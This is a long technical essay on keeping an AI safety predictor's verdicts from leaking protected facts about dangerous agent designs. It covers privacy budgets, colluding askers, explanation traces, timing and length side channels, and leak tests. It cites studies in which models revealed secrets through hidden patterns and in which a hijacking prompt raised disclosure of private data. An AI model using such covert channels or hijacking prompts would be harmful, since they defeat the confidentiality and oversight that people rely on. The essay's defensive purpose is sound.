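The run's total privacy loss is ε, however many times the reply is "below". Suppose every risk estimate differs by at most Δ between two possible worlds. If the noisy threshold were Δ higher in the riskier world, every question answered "below" in the other world would also be answered "below" there. With the noise in step 1, a shift of that size changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and this one shift covers all the "below" replies. The single "above" reply accounts for the other e^(ε/2). A programme that reviews 100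 designs and raises three alarms therefore has the privacy loss of three runs instead of 100 replies.

AboveThreshold doesn't help with the network agent. The forecast is 10% if the method doesn't work and 70% if it does, so Δ is 60 percentage points, and with an epsilon of 1 the noise added to each estimate would have an average size of 240 points. AboveThreshold suits facts that affect every answer slightly, such as whether one company's incident reports were in the training data. If such a fact can move an estimate by at most a tenth of a point, the average size of the noise is 0.4 points, and the standard accuracy bound for 100 questions is about 7 points with 95% confidence. With a threshold of 20%, estimates under 13% or over 27% would therefore nearly always get the right reply.

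### Reporting only clear improvements

Developers usually revise a design and resubmit it, and they learn what each revision did from every change in the reply. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have the same problem. Entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score calculated from hidden test data. An entrant who submits random guesses, keeps the higher-scoring ones and combines them can climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the task.

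In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy called the Ladder. If a new submission beats the best reported score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. They proved that the reported best stays close to the true best, with an error that grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of submissions.

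For design review, the score would be the risk. Suppose the step is 5 percentage points and a developer submits six versions in turn.

| Version | Estimated risk | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 68% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 75% | 40% |
| 5 | 38% | 40% |
| 6 | 12% | 10% |

The developer can't tell that version 4 was much worse than version 3 and version 5 slightly better. Since the reply can only go down, in steps of 5 points, the replies to 100 submissions can reveal at most about 75 bits. Reporting each submission's risk rounded to the nearest 5 points would allow up to 439 bits.

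Seventy-five bits is still enough to reveal a secret like "the rehearsal step is what matters", and the Ladder reports the changes that would reveal it, such as a drop from 70% to 15% when a developer removes that step. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep scores accurate, so it hides small effects and lucky results but reports large effects. A developer can also reset the best score by starting again under a new project name. The format suits a team that already knows why its agent works and wants to make it safer, but it would reveal too much to anyone still trying to find out why the agent works.

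### Releasing answers at random

Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism that needs no noise in the answers themselves. The system returns the real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. To set t, the designer calculates the expected leakage of the worst question for the worst-placed attacker, using their measure that counts only growing belief in the harmful answer, and divides the allowed leakage by it:

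t = allowed leakage per answer / worst-case leakage per answer

If the result is more than 1, the system always answers. As with any random refusal, an empty reply reveals nothing.

They also bound what k answers leak together at k times the allowance, plus a term for any connection between the answers that the secret doesn't explain. The questions about the permissions list show why that term is needed. The bound assumes that the mechanism has no access to earlier exchanges, since an attacker can always open a new conversation.

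By this measure, a plain verdict on the network agent leaks at most 0.16 bits, reaching that maximum when the asker starts at about 30%. If the designer wants ten verdicts, connected only by the method, to leak no more than this in total, each can leak a tenth as much. That makes t 0.1, so an asker with ten questions gets one answer on average. In this case the mechanism just rations answers, and like other random refusals it leaves the worst case unchanged.

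Glukhov and colleagues prove that an honest user gets, on average, the fraction t of the value of the unrestricted system. A second result applies to every possible mechanism that meets the cap. An answer can teach an honest user at most the allowance plus two other quantities. The first is how much of the user's question would remain open to someone who knew the answer to the attacker's question. The second is how far the answer raises the attacker's confidence in harmless conclusions. A reviewer who asks about an unprotected network connection can therefore learn a great deal under a tight cap, but no mechanism that meets the cap allows this for a reviewer whose question is nearly the same as the attacker's.

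### Leakage ledgers

A leakage budget is a cap on total leakage, and a ledger is the running record of the leakage counted against it. Two systems from 2026 show the practical drawbacks of this accounting. Both use language models that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) limits what a cloud provider can learn about a user's private document. A small model on the user's device can read the document, while a stronger model in the cloud sees only what the user has approved, such as the question. For each token, the device starts from the cloud model's probabilities and shifts them towards what the document suggests. The size of each shift, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), counts against the answer's budget. Once the budget is used up, the shifting stops and the rest of the answer follows the cloud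 model's probabilities. The accounting would be the same for a predictor.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on school-level maths problems whose numbers were private. The table shows the share of correct answers with the smaller of their two device models.

| Budget per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 16 nats | 1% |
| 32 nats | 6% |
| 64 nats | 49% |
| No limit (average charge 71 nats) | 75% |

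The cloud model alone also got about 1%, so a budget of 16 nats gave practically no benefit. Yet 16 nats is far too much to protect a short secret, since a random six-digit code contains only 13.8 nats. A budget of 4 nats caps the chance of guessing the code at 34%, and capping it at 1 in 1,000 requires a budget of 0.006 nats. In a test with codes planted in documents, no code appeared in an answer at 4 or 16 nats, but at 16 nats the guarantee no longer applies, so that result is only an observation.

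Whether a method works is a much shorter secret than a six-digit code. If an asker starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, keeping that chance to 60% requires a leakage budget of 0.02 nats. One plain verdict on the network agent leaks ten times that. The bound implies that this verdict could raise the chance to at most 81%, close to the true figure of 80%.

Yuan and colleagues also had the cloud model write a small program, which the device then ran on the private numbers. This solved 69% of the problems and leaked nothing. A question that avoids the secret altogether can protect it better than any limit on what the answers reveal together. For the network agent, one such question is "is the risk below 5% with approval?"

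The other system counts far less privacy loss. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) adapts a small language model to private text and aims to hide which records it learned from. The researchers trained 128 versions, each on a random selection of about half the records, and secretly chose one as the real model. For every token, the system compares the predictions of all 128 versions and adds noise in proportion to their disagreement. It adds none where they all agree, which happened at 83% of positions.

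The total leakage is at most the budget per token times the number of tokens. With a budget of 2^−32 nats per token, an attacker guessing whether a given record was in the training data is right at most 51.08% of the time after a million tokens, compared with 50% by chance. The model kept 74% of the accuracy it had gained from the private text. PMixED, an earlier method that spreads a fixed differential-privacy budget over all the tokens, kept at most 56% of the gain possible without privacy protection, and between 1% and 3% by a million tokens.

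This system's ledger re-estimates an attacker's beliefs after every token and sets the next token's noise accordingly. A predictor's ledger should probably do the same, because the same reply reveals more to an asker whose prior belief is 50% than to one at 5%. The fixed amount counted as leakage was conservative, since measured leakage was only about 17% of it.

However, the guarantee hides only which version is real, not what the versions have in common. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani simulated versions that had memorised a planted string perfectly. The budget kept attackers from telling whether the real version was one of them, but the system still emitted the string at nearly the same rate. Similarly, if 128 versions of a predictor all concluded from public science that a method works, the ledger would record no leakage, yet the asker would learn the protected fact. A ledger for capability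 detail therefore has to compare worlds in which the method works with worlds in which it fails, not just different sets of training data.

### Askers who pool their answers

A budget for each asker fails if askers share what they learn. Suppose each may have one flipped verdict, and ten of them submit different designs that use the same method. If the method works, about six of the ten get "unsafe". When they pool the replies, their belief that the method works rises from 20% to 63%, although none of them could have got past 33% alone. The guarantee for the group only limits the change in odds to a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, which is no protection.

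If the noise depends on who is asking, pooling is even easier, because eleven accounts can submit the same design and take the majority answer. The noise should therefore be the same for everyone.

Keeping one ledger for each protected fact, and counting every answer against it no matter who asks, is safer. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend one ledger for each private document, since budgets add across answers about it. This treats every answer as if it were public, which is often realistic because companies announce that their designs have passed. But it also lets strangers use up each other's budget. A rival could submit twenty worthless designs based on a competitor's method and leave no budget for the competitor's real design.

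Giving each group a separate ledger keeps one group from using up another's allowance, but it limits the total revealed only if the groups don't share answers. Two safety institutes bound by confidentiality agreements might count as separate, but two anonymous accounts can't. An intermediate option is a common ledger that reserves a share for each credentialed organisation. The total then stays within the cap even if they all collude, and no organisation can use another's share.

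### When the budget runs out

Once the ledger reaches its cap, the predictor has to stop giving informative answers about that fact, including the ones people most want. The stopping point must not reveal anything either. If a revealing answer uses more of the budget than an uninformative one, an asker who sees the budget run out early learns that the answers were revealing. The fixed charge in Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani avoids this, because anyone can count the tokens and predict when the system will stop. But it wastes budget, by a factor of about six in their tests. AboveThreshold can charge by result only because the asker sees every alarm anyway.

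Both 2026 systems fall back on public information when the budget runs out. For the network agent, they would return the 22% forecast, which a careless reader might mistake for a new assessment. For safety verdicts, it is better to return "no prediction", as long as the standing rule against building without a verdict applies.

It is therefore important not to use up the budget on drafts. A company could use its own tests and trusted reviewers for early versions and save the predictor's verdict for the version it intends to build. The format's designer can also reserve part of the budget for alarms, so the predictor can still warn about a design that seems far more dangerous than the rest. This reserve has to count toward the published cap, because an alarm leaks information whether or not it is counted.

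Refilling the budget at regular intervals would defeat its purpose, because epsilons add across months as well as across questions. A monthly allowance of ln 3 lets the odds shift by a factor of up to 531,441 over a year. A ledger can safely reopen once the fact is public. Before then, someone with the authority to reopen it must decide that further safety answers are worth more than the secret.

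## Controlling wording, explanations and timing, and testing the result

A leakage budget works only if it counts everything the asker receives. Besides the verdict, this usually includes things such as an explanation and the response's wording, length and arrival time. Each of these can be a side channel, meaning anything other than the intended answer that carries information.

### Explanation traces

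The Scientist AI can estimate a probability in two ways. Its predictor can estimate it directly, or a component called the Explainer can first propose statements that bear on the question, which the predictor then judges and averages over. In the second case, Bengio and colleagues allow the system to return the statements with the probability as an explanation trace. They compare the trace to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first impression does.

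For the network agent, the obvious statement to propose is that the untried method works. If the predictor gives this statement 90%, its forecast of harm is 64%. An asker who sees only "64%" would need to know the risk with and without a working method to recover the 90%. The trace includes all these figures and the protected fact in plain words. A trace of five statements from a stock of 1,000 can carry up to 43 bits, far more than needed to identify one of a dozen parts.

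The trace is also the best way to check a verdict, because without it a mistaken "safe" looks the same as a correct one. For example, a reader might notice from the trace that the predictor assumed a person must approve every change when the design makes approval optional.

Deleting the sensitive lines doesn't hide how much they add to the risk estimate. If the remaining statements support a risk of only 10% but the reported risk is 64%, the reader can tell that the deleted lines account for the other 54 points.

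Current language models often repeat private information in their reasoning. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, put invented personal details into the prompts of six models that were under a policy not to restate them. They ran 100 tests for each of 11 types of data. When asked only for the data, the models disclosed it in 52.3% of tests on average. When the researchers also demanded step-by-step reasoning, the average rose to 86.3%. Llama 3.3's disclosure of email addresses rose from 1% of tests to 100%. The second prompt was a deliberate attempt to hijack the model, so the rise isn't due to reasoning alone.

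Information can leak even if it never appears in the final answer. Yuan and colleagues, who built the leakage ledger for private documents, also tested a common design in which a small model on the user's device drafts text and a cloud model accepts or rejects it. In their test with planted codes, no code appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions the whole code reached the cloud in a rejected draft. A predictor could leak in a similar way through a draft explanation shown to the asker before the final version, or through a log file the asker can open.

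### Who gets the explanation

The simplest policy is to give no explanation to anyone. This leaks nothing beyond the verdict, but nobody can catch a bad verdict until something goes wrong. That is a serious drawback when the predictor has never assessed this kind of agent.

A better policy is to show the trace only to a separate, credentialed reviewer with no stake in building the agent. The reviewer either upholds the verdict or replaces it with "no prediction". The format already allows that reply, but it can still leak information. If reviewers object more often to verdicts on novel designs that work, "no prediction" becomes evidence that a design works, as with any refusal that depends on the answer. Follow-up questions are even riskier, because asking a company what its rehearsal step does after a failed login suggests that the step matters. It would be safer to send every company the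 same questionnaire before the assessment starts.

The reviewer could be another language model, but it needs a restricted format too. The reviewing model that Ahrend and colleagues tried during development repeated its instructions and wrote long replies, which risked leaking more. After they gave it a short prompt and a strict output format, it returned only what the format allowed.

The asker can still get a readable reply if a simple program writes it from a fixed template:

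> This design is not cleared. The question is whether, within one year, the agent will take an action that its operators have forbidden, and the limit on that probability is 5%. Every design that is not cleared gets this wording, including designs that the predictor could not assess.

The program should fill the template only with the verdict and details from the published question. Adding even a short reason can undo the protection. In the example of the network agent, whose verdict is always right, suppose that 10% of all designs have an ordinary fault, such as a badly set permission, that makes them unsafe. The remaining unsafe designs are dangerous because their method works. If each "unsafe" verdict comes with a reason, which is the fault whenever there is one, 100 designs divide as follows.

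| Reply | Working designs | Failing designs | Belief that the method works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, because of an ordinary fault | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Unsafe, because it could get round its operators | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| Safe | 6 | 72 | 8% |

Including the reason raises the leakage from 0.21 bits to 0.34, and 12 of the 14 unsafe designs that work now get a reply that proves they work. A template can safely name an ordinary fault, since that reply leaves the asker thinking there is a 20% chance that the method works. But then an "unsafe" verdict with no reason means that the method works. A company that needs to know about ordinary faults would do better to ask about them in a separate question that every applicant must ask.

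### High-level partial answers

As a compromise between refusing and answering, language-model developers have tried having the model discuss a risky topic in general terms and omit the details. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier models learned to judge the user's intent from the prompt and then either comply or refuse. One of them, o3, gave full instructions for igniting fireworks material from a distance in response to one request, but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

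The new training judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply with the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A detailed but dangerous reply scores 0 for safety and so gets no reward. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it doesn't help. The highest reward on a risky question therefore goes to the most helpful reply the policy allows.

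The researchers compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad ends, and by 10 points on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the team also trained a pair of models that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers compared the pair on 2,000 prompts and rated 90% of replies safe from the model trained with the new method, against 87% from the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

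These results are encouraging for a chatbot, but they don't measure whether a safety verdict withholds the detail it should. OpenAI's policy permits general overviews, so an automatic grader that applies the policy will pass them. The human reviewers, who didn't see the policy, rated the risk of enabling harm. Nobody checked whether readers learned a particular fact.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested the assumption that general answers are safe. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with the same task in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious form, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use form. They then sorted 20 models' replies to the dual-use prompts by type and had another model judge whether each was unsafe.

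| Type of reply | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| High-level answer on the requested topic | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |

Refusals were too rare to include. High-level answers did no better than direct ones, perhaps partly because models choose them for riskier prompts. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that removing procedural detail does not necessarily remove risk, because an abstract answer can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Models were also less consistently safe when explaining or troubleshooting than when asked for plans and procedures, and telling a company why its agent is dangerous involves both explaining and troubleshooting.

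Wording also mattered, as in 25% of the paraphrase sets a model gave safe replies to some versions and unsafe replies to others. After giving an unsafe answer, some models, notably GPT-5.4, often recognised on a second look that the prompt called for a limited one. The automatic judge is a weakness of the study. Its harm scores for dual-use replies differed from the human average by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single human typically differed by 0.56. The prompts are also synthetic, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between 58% and 19%.

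A high-level answer withholds instructions, but these are only the most detailed of the three levels of capability detail. For example, "The danger comes from how well this agent rehearses its plans" contains no procedure, but it reveals that the method works and which part matters. An asker with a finished design already has the instructions, so a high-level answer withholds only what they already know.

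Answering a safer version of the task looks more promising. For the network agent, the predictor could give a yes/no answer to "is the risk below 5% with approval?", which asks about a safeguard instead of the agent's abilities. The designer has to choose the safer question in advance, because a predictor that picks a question for each design reveals something by its choice.

### Secrets that show through ordinary text

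A reply can reveal a secret without mentioning it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave language models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. Another copy of the model then read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one that matched a given word. Over 420 trials per model, accuracy reached 79%, compared with 50% for guessing, although the secret word didn't appear in any story. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

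When a stricter instruction told models to avoid anything associated with the word, the effect mostly reversed. Accuracy for Opus fell from 78% to 25%, so a reader who reversed every guess would have been right 75% of the time. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a lighthouse in at least 10 of 15 stories, whatever the secret was, yet it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

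Short jokes leaked nothing measurable, with accuracy between 46% and 55%. Their brevity was part of the reason, but Opus also wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so those jokes couldn't reveal which secret it held. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories but leaked for only one of the five models tested, presumably because their structure leaves the model fewer choices.

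Numbers can also leak. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026), researchers told eight commercial models to protect a secret number. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then sent ordinary requests, such as one for a list of four-digit numbers, and trained a small model to guess the secret from the replies.

The guesser recovered every two-digit secret held by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also recovered 82% of Opus's four-digit secrets, compared with a one in 10,000 chance for a random guess. These are the best results from many prompts and guessing methods. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more.

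Fairoze and colleagues think suppression causes the leak. A model that must not reveal 4,721 tends to leave it out of its lists, and the gap becomes visible over many lists. Consistent with this, the guesser did no better than chance on Opus when a terse instruction told the model to keep the number private, but recovered 64% of the digits when the instruction was long and emphatic. Across the eight models, more suppression went with more leakage, but most of that correlation comes from the difference between the leaky and the resistant models.

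The two studies found leaks in different tasks. Open-ended prompts leaked words in the first study but almost nothing about numbers in the second, where number lists leaked most. A secret seems to show up wherever the task gives the model choices related to it, which makes it hard to clear a type of text as safe in general.

### What this implies for short fixed formats

A short fixed format limits these leaks because the model has few choices to make. A yes/no reply can leak at most one bit, however subtly the model's internal state influences the choice. Shortness alone doesn't guarantee such a limit, because a freely written 12-word sentence can take an enormous number of forms. The short jokes were harmless because they hardly varied.

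If a separate program writes the text, it should receive only the verdict, so that it can't reveal anything more about the secret fact. Instructions to hide the fact are a poor substitute because, in both studies, they sometimes made it easier to recover.

The studies don't show that a predictor's own sentences would leak in the same way. The secrets were single words, numbers and user details that the researchers placed in the model's context, the text it reads before replying. A predictor's knowledge that a method works would instead come from training or its own reasoning. Fairoze and colleagues found leakage for the value the model was told to protect, while other numbers in the same context stayed at chance. A predictor without such an instruction might therefore have nothing to suppress, but it might leak more, because an honest explanation of a risk would draw on the protected fact.

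### Reply length and response time

An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection can't read the replies but can usually see how long each one is and when it arrives. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes how to exploit this when a language model classifies a text and explains its choice. Explanations for one class tend to be longer than for another, so the number of tokens reveals the class, and the eavesdropper can use the response time as a proxy for the number of tokens. In translation, the same approach identified the output language among more than 12 with an average precision of 77% to 83%, depending on the model.

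The program hides differences in reply length by adding blank characters to every reply until it is as long as the longest template. It sends each reply all at once, because sending it word by word would let an observer count the words.

Response time is harder to control because the predictor may need longer for some questions. The direct estimate is presumably quick, while the Explainer takes time to propose statements. Suppose the network agent's format merges "unsafe" and "could not settle" into "not cleared", an answer that leaves the asker's belief that the method works at 35%. If the predictor settles a design within a minute but works for an hour on the ones it can't settle, the asker can tell the two apart by the response time. A quick "not cleared" means "unsafe" and raises the belief to 64%, while a slow one lowers it to 20%.

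A reply's arrival time can carry more information when it is measured more precisely. If replies can arrive in any second of an hour, there are 3,600 possible times, which can carry up to 11.8 bits, far more than the verdict contains.

The surrounding software can reduce the information carried by a reply's timing by releasing replies only at scheduled times. If replies can go out only after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 minutes, there are seven slots, so the release time carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If a reply is ready after 20 minutes, the software holds it until minute 32. With a single slot, such as noon the next day, the release time carries no information, but even easy questions wait until noon.

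Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, turned this tradeoff into a general method. Their mitigator delays a system's outputs to bound how much information the timing can leak. A designer can choose any bound, but a tighter one slows the system more. The method treats the system as a black box, so the designer doesn't need to know why some questions take longer.

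The response slot must not depend on the hidden answer. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extended the method so that the predicted response time can depend on any public information. A predictor could therefore give a 200-page design a later slot than a two-page one, because the asker already knows the length. Giving later slots to designs that the predictor rates as promising would leak information about the answer, just as an answer-based refusal would.

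The system's designer also needs a rule for missed deadlines. Suppose the software returns "no prediction" when the predictor hasn't finished in time, and this happens to 10% of designs that work and 1% of those that fail. That reply multiplies the odds that a design works by 10, so an asker who gave it a 20% chance would now give it 71%. The Scientist AI could avoid this by giving its direct estimate at the deadline. That estimate may be less accurate, so the designer should allow a wider margin of error for every reply, not just the late ones.

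Any information that timing still reveals belongs in the leakage ledger. Yuan and colleagues' ledger covers only message content, and they point out that timing can depend on private data and lies outside their guarantee.

### Testing for leaks

A designer can use assumed figures to calculate how much a verdict leaks, but only a test can show whether the finished system leaks in other ways. The following procedure adapts the one that Fairoze and colleagues used for secrets in a model's context.

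1. Choose a protected fact with two versions, such as "the method works" and "the method fails". Plant one version at random in each trial.
2. Ask permitted questions through the complete system. Record everything an asker could observe, including the wording, length and arrival time of replies and any refusals.
3. Train a guesser on some of the trials, telling it which version each one contained. For each version, it estimates how often each reply occurs.
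4. Give the guesser new trials. It multiplies the probabilities of the replies it sees under each version and picks the version with the larger product.
5. Compare its success with the best guess from the prior alone, and report an upper bound as well as the measured rate.

The easiest way to plant a fact is to write it into a private note that the predictor reads before answering. Like the tests with secret words and numbers, this doesn't test for leaks of knowledge learned in training. A more realistic test would train two small copies of the predictor, one on records in which an invented method works and one on records in which it fails. This costs more, and small copies may leak less than the real system. In the study of secret words, the smallest models showed no leakage, while larger ones in the same families showed a lot.

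Reading the replies for mentions of the secret isn't enough. Fairoze and colleagues also tried to tell, from routine replies, which personal facts a model had in its context. A language model that looked for explicit mentions found 8% of the facts that were there and falsely flagged 2.4% of those that weren't. A guesser trained on the model's own replies found 14% at the same false-alarm rate. The test should also count results below chance, because 25% accuracy in a two-way test is as informative as 75%.

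The comparison with the prior matters because always guessing "fails" is right 80% of the time when only 20% of methods work. Planting the two versions equally often and adjusting the result for the actual prior afterwards is simpler. Suppose the guesser says "works" in 60% of trials where the method works and in 20% of those where it fails. A "works" guess then triples the odds that the method works, so an asker who starts at 20% would reach 43%.

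The last step guards against reading too much into a clean result. Yuan and colleagues found no leaks in 48 trials of their protocol and reported that the true rate could still be as high as 6.1%, with 95% confidence. The bound comes from asking which leak rate p would produce 48 clean trials in a row only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^48 = 0.05

To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 clean trials, and to show that it is below 0.1%, nearly 3,000.

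A guesser choosing between two versions of a fact will sometimes be right by chance, so the bound applies to its success rate. If it is right in 104 of 200 balanced trials, its measured rate is 52%, but the true rate could be about 58%. If its errors are equally common in both directions, a reply could then multiply an asker's odds by about 1.4, enough to raise their confidence in one version from 20% to 26%. Because the success rate is an average, it can stay near 50% even if a rare reply occurs only for methods that work. The report should therefore also list how often each reply occurred with each version.

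Even a good upper bound applies only to the guesser the tester used. Opus matched secret words to DeepSeek's stories with 87% accuracy, while DeepSeek itself managed 78%. Using several different guessers gives a better estimate, and testers need to repeat the test whenever the predictor or the templates change.

A fixed format also allows a check that needs no guesser. Because the asker should receive only the verdict and a standard template, a separate program can rebuild the whole reply from the published question and the verdict, then compare it with what the system sent. Yuan and colleagues ran this check on their protocol and reproduced all 57,372 recorded exchanges. Any mismatch in wording, length or release slot exposes a side channel. If everything matches, only the verdict still needs analysis.

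### Testing whether the verdict helps

A format that always returns "no prediction" would pass every leak test, so the designer also needs to know whether askers make better safety decisions with the format than without it.

The reviewers in OpenAI's study chose the reply they found more helpful, but people may prefer a friendly explanation and still make the same decision they would have made without it. A better test asks participants to approve or reject past agent designs whose outcomes are on record but unknown to them. The tester randomly assigns participants to three groups. The first sees only a description of each design and the general accident rate, the second also sees the format's reply, and the third sees the predictor's exact probability. The tester then counts how many unsafe designs each group approves and how many safe ones it rejects.

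Before running the test, a designer can calculate how well people would do if they used the replies perfectly. If the penalty is 10 points for approving an unsafe network agent and 1 point for rejecting a safe one, the lowest-penalty policy without a verdict is to reject all 100 designs, for a total of 78 points.

| Format | Unsafe designs approved | Safe designs rejected | Total cost | Strongest belief that the method works |
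|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0 | 78 | 78 | 20% |
| Always-right yes/no verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| "Cleared" or "not cleared", with 30% unsettled | 0 | 23 | 23 | 35% |
| Yes/no verdict, flipped a quarter of the time | 5.5 | 19.5 | 74.5 | 33% |

The last two formats raise the asker's belief by about the same amount, so a designer who ran only the leak test would see little difference between them. But the flipped verdict is hardly better than no verdict at these costs.

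Real participants will do worse than this, because some will ignore a "not cleared" verdict and others will treat "cleared" as a guarantee. The test has to be large enough to detect a realistic effect. If 22% of approved designs are unsafe without the verdict and 9% are unsafe with it, a tester needs about 120 approved designs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each participant judges many designs.

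The same method can show whether giving reviewers an explanation trace is worth the risk. The tester plants some wrong verdicts, gives the trace to half the reviewers, and counts how many wrong verdicts each half overturns. If the two halves do equally well, the predictor can stop producing traces for review, which leaves one fewer document to keep secret.
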